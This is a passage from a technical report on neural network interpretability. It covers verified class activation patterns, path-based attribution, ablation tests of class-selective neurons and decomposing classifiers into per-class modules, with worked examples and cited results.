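One pass is enough if the verifier always gives an answer. If freeing a neuron lets in a counterexample, freeing it later would let in the same one, because later patterns have fewer marks.

The order in which we free neurons can change the result, as in the three-neuron network. The inputs (3, −1) and (2, −2) have the pattern (1, 0, 1) and belong to class A. We can free the neurons in the order h1, h2, h3 or in reverse.

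| Order | Pattern tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h1 first | (\*, 0, 1) | Fails at (−1, −2), where both scores are 0 |
| | (1, \*, 1) | Proved |
| | (1, \*, \*) | Fails at (1, 3) |
| h3 first | (1, 0, \*) | Proved |
| | (1, \*, \*) | Fails at (1, 3) |
| | (\*, 0, \*) | Fails at (−1, −2) |

The first order ends with (1, \*, 1) and the second with (1, 0, \*). Both are minimal because freeing either remaining neuron breaks the guarantee. But (1, \*, 1) matches every input where A has the higher score, while (1, 0, \*) misses (3, 1) and any other input where x2 is positive. A minimal pattern therefore may not cover as many inputs as possible. A sensible order would probably begin with the neurons on which the class agrees least, because their marks exclude the most inputs.

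Coarsen needs one call to the verifier for each fixed neuron, plus the initial check. Geng and colleagues therefore also tried two faster methods. StochCoarsen frees a random group of neurons in each step and continues from any pattern that the verifier can still prove. OptAdvPrune first runs attacks to find misclassified images, then keeps only the marks that at least one such image contradicts, and uses the verifier only at the end.

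OptAdvPrune may keep too few marks for a proof. In the network with three neurons, suppose the pattern for A is (1, 1, 1) and the attack finds the input (1, 3), whose pattern is (1, 1, 0). The method then keeps only the mark on h3. The resulting pattern (\*, \*, 1) doesn't guarantee class A, because the input (−1, −2) matches it and gives A no higher score than B. The attack didn't find that input, so the verifier must still check the final pattern.

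For the digit 0 in the MNIST network, the methods gave these results:

| Method | Fixed neurons | Calls to the verifier | Training coverage | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote at δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 79.50% | 71.51% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.68% | 98.78% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.19% | 93.01% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 83.13% | 81.32% |

Coarsen freed 271 neurons and raised coverage of the test images by 27 percentage points, from 71.51% to 98.78%. The gain is probably closer to 20 points, because the 2022 paper's counts give 79.1% for what should be the same starting pattern. The later figure of 71.51% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 980 images, whereas 98.78% is 968 of them.

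Even the smaller gain is large, because it raises the pattern's coverage to that of a unanimous vote (98.7% for this digit), with a guarantee that most unanimous patterns can't have.

About 94% of the training images that failed to match the voted pattern match the shorter one, so they disagreed with the voted pattern only on the 271 freed neurons. If every image that failed had disagreed on just one neuron, with the disagreements spread evenly over the 751, only about 36% would have become matches. The paper doesn't explain why the neurons the proof didn't need were so often the ones that excluded images. The order in which Coarsen tried the neurons might be part of the reason, and repeating the search in other orders would help test this.

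On the network for the Wisconsin breast cancer data, Coarsen reduced the number of fixed neurons in the two classes' patterns from 102 and 93 to 31 and 32. Test coverage rose from 81.40% to 95.35% for one class and from 80.28% to 94.37% for the other.

Geng and colleagues also estimate how much larger the regions became. They start from a training image near the middle of the region and change one input value at a time until the input no longer matches the pattern. They then multiply the resulting ranges to get a volume. For the digit 0, this volume grew by a factor of 10^8. Widening the range of each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by only 2.4% would produce the same increase. The estimate is rough, because an image with several pixels near their limits at once may not match the pattern.

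Because of timeouts, the final pattern may not be minimal. The verifier had five minutes for each call, and if it reached no answer, Coarsen kept the neuron. The guarantee for the final pattern still holds, since every change the method accepted had a proof, but some of the 480 marks may remain only because the verifier was too slow. The paper doesn't separate these from the marks whose removal produced a counterexample. At five minutes each, 751 calls can take more than 62 hours, and a longer limit could add many more.

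Geng and colleagues suggest that minimal patterns show which neurons are responsible for robust predictions. The example with h3 gives reason to doubt this, because the minimal pattern (1, \*, 1) includes h3, which has no effect on the scores, and leaves out h2, whose value is the entire score of class B. A neuron's mark can be necessary because it helps identify the right set of inputs, even if the network doesn't use that neuron to classify them.

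### What current verifiers can handle

The class guarantees above come from networks with about a thousand neurons. The 2026 competition shows what general-purpose verifiers can now do, although its tasks constrain inputs and outputs rather than hidden neurons. Ladner and colleagues list 3,373 tasks in the main part. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

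α,β-CROWN calculates bounds for many cases in parallel on a graphics processor and splits undecided neurons into on and off. A class pattern amounts to making some of these splits in advance, so this kind of verifier should suit it well. The studies of class patterns used the older Marabou, and newer programs might resolve some of its timeouts.

What a verifier can prove depends as much on the input region as on the size of the network. The competition includes 18 tasks for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters (weights and biases), but some of them allow only a single pixel to change. Its two vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and each input value can change by at most 1/255. Most tasks cover only a small neighbourhood of an input or part of the input space. One set, called cersyve, covers an entire bounded input space, but its networks have just two to six inputs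 and at most about 4,000 parameters.

A guarantee that covers every matching 784-pixel image is unusual. It was probably possible for the digit 1 because the pattern fixes 745 of the network's 1,024 neurons. A minimal pattern loses part of this advantage, since the verifier must consider both the active and inactive states of each neuron that is no longer fixed.

Proofs can be hard even for small regions. Six image networks in the competition had special training to make robustness easier to prove. Before selecting the tasks, the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. It reached no answer for 2,994 of the 60,000 images, or 5%. The share was highest, at 14%, for a network that classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

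### The untested guarantee for VGG-19

Geng and colleagues also built patterns for the ImageNet classifier VGG-19, but could not prove that every input matching a pattern receives its class. They recorded the 8,192 neurons in the network's fully connected layers for five classes, including box turtles and acorn squashes. The voted patterns fixed between 691 and 1,978 neurons and covered 29% to 40% of the test images.

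The researchers tested the patterns with attacks instead of proving that matching inputs receive the class. They started with images that the network classified correctly and that matched their class's pattern. For each image, they used two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, to generate 100 altered versions that the network misclassified. None of the altered versions matched the original class's pattern, either for the voted patterns or for the smaller ones that OptAdvPrune selected.

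The strength of this evidence depends on the attacks' objective. The paper describes them only as producing misclassified images, with no requirement to keep the fixed neurons in their marked states. An attack that changes the class will usually switch many neurons, and a single change among hundreds of fixed neurons is enough to prevent a match. A much harder test would penalize every fixed neuron that leaves its marked state, so that the attack searches for a misclassified image that still matches the pattern. Finding such an image would disprove the class guarantee, while failing to find one would be stronger evidence for the guarantee than the existing result, though not a proof.

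The test also needs a comparison with harmless changes. The patterns already reject 60% to 71% of ordinary test images from their own class. If slight noise that leaves the prediction unchanged also prevented most matches, rejecting every attack would be weak evidence that the patterns detect anything specific to attacks.

The coverage figures also have a problem. OptAdvPrune only removes marks, so its patterns should match at least as many images as the voted patterns do, but the reported coverage falls from 29.23% to 25.68% for acorn squashes and from 33.84% to 23.07% for confectionery. Either the patterns or the test images must have differed in some other way.

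Geng and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM heat maps, which highlight the important parts of an image. They removed the fully connected neurons that the pattern leaves free and recalculated the maps. The maps stayed nearly the same with the pattern of the image's own class but highlighted different areas with the pattern of another class. This suggests that the fixed neurons carry information about the class. It doesn't help prove the guarantee, because heat maps for a few images can't rule out a counterexample among other inputs.

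### What a proof leaves open

A class guarantee covers only inputs that match the pattern. For the digit 1 at δ = 0.99, 176 of the 1,135 test images don't match, though the network may still classify nearly all of them correctly. With the minimal pattern for the digit 0, only 12 of 980 don't match. These counts come from MNIST's test images, and digits from another source, with thicker strokes or scanned on a different machine, might match much less often.

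The proof also concerns the network's prediction, not what the image shows. The voted pattern for the digit 0 at δ = 0.99 has one false match in the test set. If the guarantee for this pattern holds over the whole input space, the network must predict 0 for that image, whatever its label. Either the prediction or the label is wrong, and the proof doesn't establish which. Under the same guarantee, the network must also predict 0 for a matching image that resembles no digit. Geng and colleagues call the digit 1 pattern a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of that digit, but it would be more accurate to call it a sufficient condition for the network to predict 1.

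The doubtful 7 mentioned earlier fits the paper's description of a 1, and its caption refers to the verified pattern. But in the paper's counts, no test image of another digit matches the digit 1 pattern at δ = 0.99. The image probably matches only the δ = 1 pattern, which has no guarantee.

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the main part of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. Because such errors are serious, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs with rounded numbers, so when two classes have almost equal scores, the network's prediction could differ from the class that was proved. The organisers eventually want to require every verifier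 to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

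## Testing whether the listed neurons do the work

A proof can guarantee the class for every matching input without showing that the network uses the fixed neurons to reach its answer. In the previous section, neuron h3 made a proof possible even though it had no effect on any score. To find out what the neurons in a class summary do, we have to measure their contributions, then change the network and see what happens.

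### Three claims about a neuron

The claim that a network uses a neuron to recognise a class can mean that the neuron is active for the class's inputs, that it contributes to the class's score, or that the network would stop predicting the class without it. A neuron may meet only some of these conditions.

We return to the small network from the beginning of the report, where a = ReLU(x1 + x2), b = ReLU(x1 − x2), c = ReLU(a − b), d = ReLU(b − 2) and y = 2c + 3d. We again assume that a second class always scores 5. The table shows what neuron a contributes through its active paths and what happens if we set a to 0.

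| Input | Output of a | Contribution of a | Score | Score without a | Prediction without a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −0.5) | 3.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Unchanged |
| (6, 1) | 7 | 14 | 13 | 9 | Unchanged |
| (4, 1) | 5 | 10 | 7 | 3 | Changes to the second class |

Neuron a is on for all three inputs. At (4, −0.5) it contributes nothing, because c is off. At (6, 1) it contributes 14, but removing it lowers the score by only 4, because c then switches off and b no longer lowers the score by 10 through c. The remaining score of 9 is still above 5, so a is necessary only at (4, 1).

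A vote on neuron states supports only the first claim, that a neuron is on. The contribution methods described earlier address the second claim, and only an intervention can test the third.

### Dividing a score among paths

The earlier contribution methods score neurons, channels or connections. Liu and colleagues calculate the contribution of a whole path by moving gradually from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real one:

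1. Draw a straight line from the baseline to the input, and divide it into small steps.
2. At each step, multiply the slopes along the path. These are how much the first neuron changes with the input value, how much the next neuron changes with the first, and so on up to the score.
3. Multiply the result by the change in the input value during that step.
4. Add up the results for all steps.

In a ReLU network, the product of the slopes is the product of the path's weights while the path is active, and 0 while it isn't. The contribution is therefore

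(input value − baseline value) × product of weights × share of the line on which the path is active.

The table applies this to the input (4, 1) with two baselines. On the line from (0, 0), b grows steadily from 0 to 3, so d is on only for the last third. On the line from (2, 1), b grows steadily from 1 to 3, so d is on for the second half. The other neurons are on throughout both lines.

| Path | Product of weights | Contribution, baseline (0, 0) | Contribution, baseline (2, 1) |
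|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → a → c → y | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| x2 → a → c → y | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x1 → b → c → y | −2 | −8 | −4 |
| x2 → b → c → y | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x1 → b → d → y | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| x2 → b → d → y | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | | 7 | 3 |

The score is 0 at (0, 0), 4 at (2, 1) and 7 at (4, 1), so each sum equals the rise in the score from the baseline. This always holds because, by the chain rule, the change in the score at every step equals the sum of these products over all paths. A computer can take only a limited number of steps, which leaves a small error.

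The first table in the report had a separate row of −6 for the bias of d. Here the bias has no row, because it delays the point at which d switches on. The path x1 → b → d → y therefore contributes 4 instead of 12.

Because the division is exact, we can add up the contributions of any group of paths. The sum over all paths through a neuron is that neuron's contribution, which is 10 for a and −3 for b with the baseline (0, 0). The sum over all paths from one pixel is the value that integrated gradients would assign to that pixel.

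What the contributions measure depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), they show where the score of 7 comes from. With (2, 1), they show why the score rises from 4 to 7, and x2 contributes nothing because it has the same value in the baseline and the input. To see which paths separate a 3 from an 8, we could use an image of an 8 as the baseline for an image of a 3.

### Finding the strongest paths

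In large networks, Liu and colleagues search only for the strongest paths. Their method builds paths from the input, one neuron at a time:

1. Work backwards from the output to find, for every neuron, the largest product of slopes on any route from it to the score. Do this separately for each step along the line from the baseline.
2. For each unfinished path, use these products to calculate an upper limit on the contribution of any complete path that begins this way, ignoring signs.
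3. Extend the unfinished path with the highest limit by one neuron, and calculate limits for the longer versions.
4. Return a complete path once its contribution is at least as large as every remaining limit, and continue until there are enough paths.

With the baseline (0, 0), the limit for paths from x1 is 4 × 2 on the first two thirds of the line and 4 × 3 on the last third, which averages to about 9.3. The limit for paths from x2 is about 2.3. The search extends x1 and soon completes the two paths that contribute 8 and −8. Both contributions are larger in size than 2.3, so the search can return these paths without extending x2.

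In a network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons each, which has about 10^28 paths, the search found the 100,000 strongest in 11 minutes on a laptop. However, it has no guaranteed limit on its running time, and it needs a lot of memory for wide networks. For GPT-2 small, storing the slopes between one pair of layers would take 2.5 terabytes.

Liu and colleagues also found that in an MNIST network with three hidden layers and more than a billion paths, less than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half of the score's rise from the baseline. About 1% of the connections in a layer, or nearly 10% of the neurons, accounted for the same amount. But 0.1% of this network's paths is about 1.6 million, far too many for anyone to examine.

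Combining the most important neurons of each layer is an inefficient way to find the strongest paths. With this method, Liu and colleagues had to examine about 10,000 times as many paths as they wanted to find. This is a reason to be cautious about any class summary that lists the top neurons of each layer and joins them with lines.

### An active neuron whose paths cancel

One neuron in the first hidden layer of this network is often on for images of the digit 3 but contributes almost nothing to their score for 3. This shows how much information a single total can leave out. Liu and colleagues chose this neuron because its activity and contribution were only weakly related, so it isn't typical.

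Two hidden layers of 128 neurons each lie between this neuron and the score for 3, giving 128 × 128 = 16,384 routes. Each route combines the paths from all pixels. On images of a 3, many routes contribute strongly, but the positive and negative contributions almost cancel. On images of other digits, the neuron consistently lowers the score for 3.

The neuron is on for 561 of the 1,012 validation images of a 3 (55%), so a vote on these images would leave it free at any threshold above 0.56. A list of neurons with large contributions to the class's own images would also omit it. Yet it helps the network avoid misclassifying other digits as a 3, which we can discover only by running the network on images of those digits.

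Liu and colleagues then intervened on groups of routes, replacing the neuron's signal with the one it sends for a black image. Replacing all positive routes changed the score by about their total contribution, and the same was true of the negative routes. When they replaced all 16,384 routes, the change was close to the small net contribution. Ablating the whole neuron would have almost no effect on the score for 3, although the neuron sends strong signals in both directions.

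Cancellation also occurs in other neurons of the layer. For each neuron, digit and output score, Liu and colleagues summed the absolute values of the contributions and divided the total by the size of the net contribution. This ratio was about three times as high for complete routes as for single connections, and the results were nearly the same in three networks trained from different random weights.

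Some of that rise is unavoidable. When we split a number into finer parts, the sum of absolute values never decreases, so only the size of the increase is a finding about these networks.

Using a black, grey, white or average image as the baseline made little difference to this neuron's positive and negative totals, and the lists of its strongest routes mostly agreed. On a few images, however, almost every route changed sign between two baselines. The neuron's output for these images lay between its outputs for the two baselines, so it was an increase from one and a decrease from the other. We shouldn't interpret the sign of a contribution if the neuron's output hardly differs from its value at the baseline.

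### Equal activation with different causes

Two inputs can also produce the same output from a neuron through different active paths. At (2, 1), the small network has a = 3 and b = 1, so c is 2. At (0.5, 1.5), it has a = 2 and b = 0, so c is again 2. Since d is off in both cases, even exact outputs from the second layer can't show whether the active paths reach c through both a and b or only through a.

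Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, sort inputs by such differences in language models. They examine the units of a transcoder, a component that imitates one feed-forward layer but has many more units, few of which are on at a time. They call these units features. Their method, CircuitLens, has four steps:

1. Sample 100 texts that activate a feature, including some that activate it only weakly.
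2. For each text, list the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most to the activation.
3. Drop any that appear on too few lists.
4. Compare the lists using the Jaccard index, and group texts with similar lists.

In the language model Gemma-2-2B, the average feature had 1.05 groups in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. So a typical feature in the later layers switched on for several reasons. For one feature in layer 12, the activating words had no clear pattern, but the words that contributed through attention showed that it responds when a text refers back to something, for example with "this" or "former".

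The number of groups depends on the clustering settings, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that some groups are only parts of a larger circuit. The features also belong to a transcoder rather than an image classifier, but the approach could still be useful for classes. Suppose a neuron in a late layer is active for every cat, but a red patch activates it in some images and the shape of the ears in others. A vote across the images would record only that the neuron is active, while grouping the images by what contributed to its activation would separate the two causes.

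### Keeping and removing the listed neurons

To find out whether the network needs the listed neurons, or can recognise the class with them alone, we have to ablate some of its neurons. A complete test has three parts, each run on held-back images of every class:

- Keep only the listed neurons, and ablate all other hidden neurons.
- Ablate only the listed neurons.
- Do both again with many random sets, each with as many neurons in every layer as the list.

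| Test | Result with the listed neurons | Result with random sets | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only | The network accepts the class and rejects others | It no longer recognises the class | The listed neurons are enough to identify the class |
| Keep only | The network accepts the class and rejects others | The same | The network has neurons to spare, and the list is nothing special |
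| Keep only | The network assigns every image to the class | Varies | The list lacks the neurons that rule out other classes |
| Ablate | Accuracy falls mainly for this class | Little change | The class depends on these neurons in particular |
| Ablate | Accuracy falls for all classes | Little change | The neurons do work that many classes share |
| Ablate | Little change | Little change | Other neurons can replace them, or they did little work |

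The random sets must match the list layer by layer because ablation does more damage in some layers than in others. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) examined three networks and found that early layers were the most sensitive. A list of mostly late-layer neurons would look unimportant next to a random set with many early-layer ones.

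Comparing the list with random sets of the same size can still favour the list. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons, 80 of them are on for a typical image of the class, and the list consists of 40 of those 80. A random set of 40 neurons would include only about 16 that are on. Ablating the list would therefore switch off more than twice as many active neurons, and would probably do more damage even if the listed neurons mattered no more than other active ones. A second group of random sets, drawn only from neurons that are usually on for the class, removes this advantage.

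A class pattern also lists neurons that are off. If an input matches the pattern, these neurons already output 0, so setting them to 0 changes nothing. For matching inputs, keeping only the neurons marked on therefore has the same effect as removing only the free neurons. The voted pattern for the digit 0 at δ = 0.99 has 273 free neurons out of 1,024. To test a neuron marked off, we would have to switch it on, for example by giving it its average output for other classes, and check whether the network still predicts the class.

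### Why the tests can mislead

The test's result depends on the value that replaces a neuron's output. Zero is the usual choice, but it can be an unusual value for a neuron that is almost always on. The neuron's average output is an alternative, but Morcos and colleagues found that it did more damage than zero in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10.

One possible reason is that many ReLU neurons are usually off. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest, for an average of 0.5. Replacing its output with 0 changes it for 10% of the images, while replacing it with 0.5 changes it for all of them. If we use an average, it should cover all classes equally, because the average for the class we are testing would give the network information about that class.

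Other neurons can also compensate for an ablation, as c did when we removed b from the small network. Liu and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues, who found that ablating one attention head in a language model often causes others to take over its effect.

If two neurons do the same job, removing only one of them has little effect. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, give this as a reason to distrust ablations of single neurons. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites a study in which removing two neurons together often did more damage than the two separate removals combined. We should therefore ablate the listed neurons all together as well as one by one.

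The effect of removing neurons also depends on how the network was trained. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks lost accuracy faster than normally trained ones as more neurons were removed. A network that has learned its task well may therefore lose little accuracy when we ablate a short list of neurons, even if it normally relies heavily on them.

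Keeping and removing can give different answers even without compensation. Liu and colleagues show this with a network that computes a score y = u + v − uv from two inputs, u and v, using a neuron p for the product uv. If both inputs are 1, the score is 1. Removing a path here means giving it an input of 0 while the other paths receive the real inputs.

| Path | Contribution | Drop in score if we remove only this path | Score if we keep only this path |
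|---|---|---|---|
| u → y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v → y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u → p → y | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| v → p → y | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The product depends on both paths through p. Removing either path removes the whole product, so the removal test counts it twice. Keeping only one path also removes the product, so that test doesn't count it at all. The contributions split the product equally between the two paths, and the contributions column is the only one that adds up to the score.

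If accuracy recovers when we retrain a network after an ablation, the remaining neurons were able to learn the task, but the original network may not have used them for it. Without retraining, some of the lost accuracy may come only from unfamiliar values in later layers, as in the on/off replacement tests described earlier. The clearest procedure is still to measure accuracy before any retraining. If we also report accuracy after retraining, the networks with randomly chosen neurons ablated need the same amount of retraining.

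### Whether class-selective neurons matter

Most of the older evidence concerns neurons that respond more strongly to one class than to others. Morcos and colleagues measured this with a selectivity index. They took a neuron's average output for the class that activates it most and its average output for all other classes, then divided the difference between the two averages by their sum. If the averages are 6 and 2, the index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

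They then ablated neurons one at a time and compared the damage with each neuron's selectivity index. On MNIST the correlation was only 0.095, so selective neurons were hardly more important than others. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so ablating more selective channels tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later ones. On ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than the rest. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that removing the most selective channels of a trained ResNet-50 did less damage than removing random ones.

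These results count against any class summary that treats a neuron's strong response to a class as evidence that the neuron is important. But they measure damage over all classes together, which is a poor test of a neuron that matters for only a few of them.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured the loss of accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Losing all accuracy on one kind would lower the network's average accuracy by at most 100 / 365 = 0.27 percentage points. When they ablated a channel that responds to beds, average accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15.

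More than half the channels in the last convolutional layer, when ablated alone, lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class. Ablating a more selective channel tended to do more damage to the class it affected most. So selectivity is a poor guide to a neuron's importance for the whole task, but a better guide to its importance for some class.

Leavitt and Morcos point out that in Zhou and colleagues' results, the class hurt most by removing a channel was not always the class the channel was selective for. Picking the largest of 365 accuracy drops also tends to exaggerate the effect, since some classes will lose accuracy by chance.

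Zhou and colleagues also compared sets of channels with random sets. They built each set by repeatedly adding the channel whose removal most harmed performance on a chosen class. Removing five channels lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets made almost no difference. Some small sets are therefore important to particular classes. But they chose the channels by the effect of removing them, so we don't know whether a vote or a ranking by contribution would have found the same ones.

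*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar mixture, with some neurons important to most classes, some to specific classes and some to none. A list for one class may include all three kinds, so we also need to run images of other classes through the network.

Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity during training instead of ablating neurons. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity, so the network could adapt from the start. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce the average index by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of roughly two points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy, in the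 most extreme case to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet.

They also checked whether the network had merely moved the selectivity from single channels to weighted combinations of channels. It had not done so in most layers, because the highest selectivity they could obtain from any such combination fell too. In the last two convolutional layers, that maximum stayed about the same, so information about the class was still present near the output but was spread over several channels.

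A network can learn to classify images with few selective neurons, but an ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has. A class pattern also combines the states of many neurons, which together can identify a class even if no single neuron does. For class summaries, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) therefore goes too far in concluding that the selectivity of single neurons may be a "red herring".

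### Splitting a network into class modules

The strongest case for class summaries comes from dividing networks into parts. In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) split classifiers for MNIST and three similar datasets (EMNIST, FMNIST and KMNIST) into one module per class. When they recombined the modules, test accuracy was at least as high as the original network's. They could also replace a module with one from another network without retraining.

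*Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021), a follow-up on convolutional networks, shows that a module containing only the neurons and connections observed for its own class tends to assign every input to that class. The method therefore also runs some images of other classes and keeps the parts of the network that respond to them. With 200 classes, it might use 1,000 images of the module's own class and 995 images of other classes, five from each. The resulting module only classifies whether an image belongs to its class.

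Class patterns have the same limitation, since the vote uses only images of one class. If we kept only the neurons marked on, the network might assign almost any image to that class. Its accuracy on images of that class would be excellent, so we would notice the problem only by testing it on other classes.

*Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) tested the modules of a ten-class network on every class. Half the images in each test set came from one class and half from the other nine. The module for class 0 was 98.48% accurate on the test set for class 0, but only 44% to 45% accurate on the test sets for other classes.

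A module that recognises only class 0 should score below 50% when tested on another class. Suppose half the test images are 3s and the rest are split evenly among the other nine classes. The module wrongly rejects all the 3s. In the other half, it correctly rejects eight of the nine classes and wrongly accepts class 0. Its accuracy is therefore 1/2 × 8/9 = 44.4%. The modules for classes 1 and 2 have almost the same figures, so each of the three responds to its own class and to little else.

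The smaller networks that Yu and colleagues built for each CIFAR-10 class, described earlier, support the same conclusion, though they accepted 11% of the images of other classes. In all these cases, part of the network is enough to recognise a class. But a different part might also have been enough, so these results don't show that the network needs that part. To test that, we would have to ablate each module in the full network and compare the damage with that from ablating random parts of the same size.

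### Testing modules near the decision boundary

Researchers initially judged modules mainly by test accuracy, but more recent work uses a stricter standard. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) argue that two networks can have nearly the same accuracy and still treat many inputs differently. They look at the decision boundary, the set of inputs where a tiny change can switch the predicted class.

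Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images lie close to the boundary, and a network rebuilt from modules disagrees with the original network on 50 of these 100. Its accuracy on the full test set still changes by at most 0.5 percentage points, and by less if some of the changes correct the original network's mistakes.

Lee and colleagues set three conditions for a successful split:

- Near the boundary, the recombined modules may disagree with the original network on no more than a chosen share of inputs.
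- The overlap between any two modules must stay below a limit.
- Each module must be clearly smaller than the original network.

The last two conditions rule out satisfying the first simply by using a full copy of the network as every module. The method looks for failures by searching for inputs where the two highest scores are close, and it also samples more widely.

Language transformers mostly met the standard, but image classifiers often failed it. The convolutional networks and vision transformers in the study lost too much of their behaviour near the boundary when split into modules. Lee and colleagues suggest that many visual tasks may be inherently hard to divide this way, but their results don't rule out that another way of choosing the modules would work better.

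The standard is also demanding for a class summary. Near the boundary between two classes, their scores are almost equal, so a small change to the network can reverse its decision. A module could fail there and still correctly describe how the network recognises clear images of a 3. It would be less reliable for explaining why the network gives an image similar scores for 3 and 8, and people often want explanations for such images.
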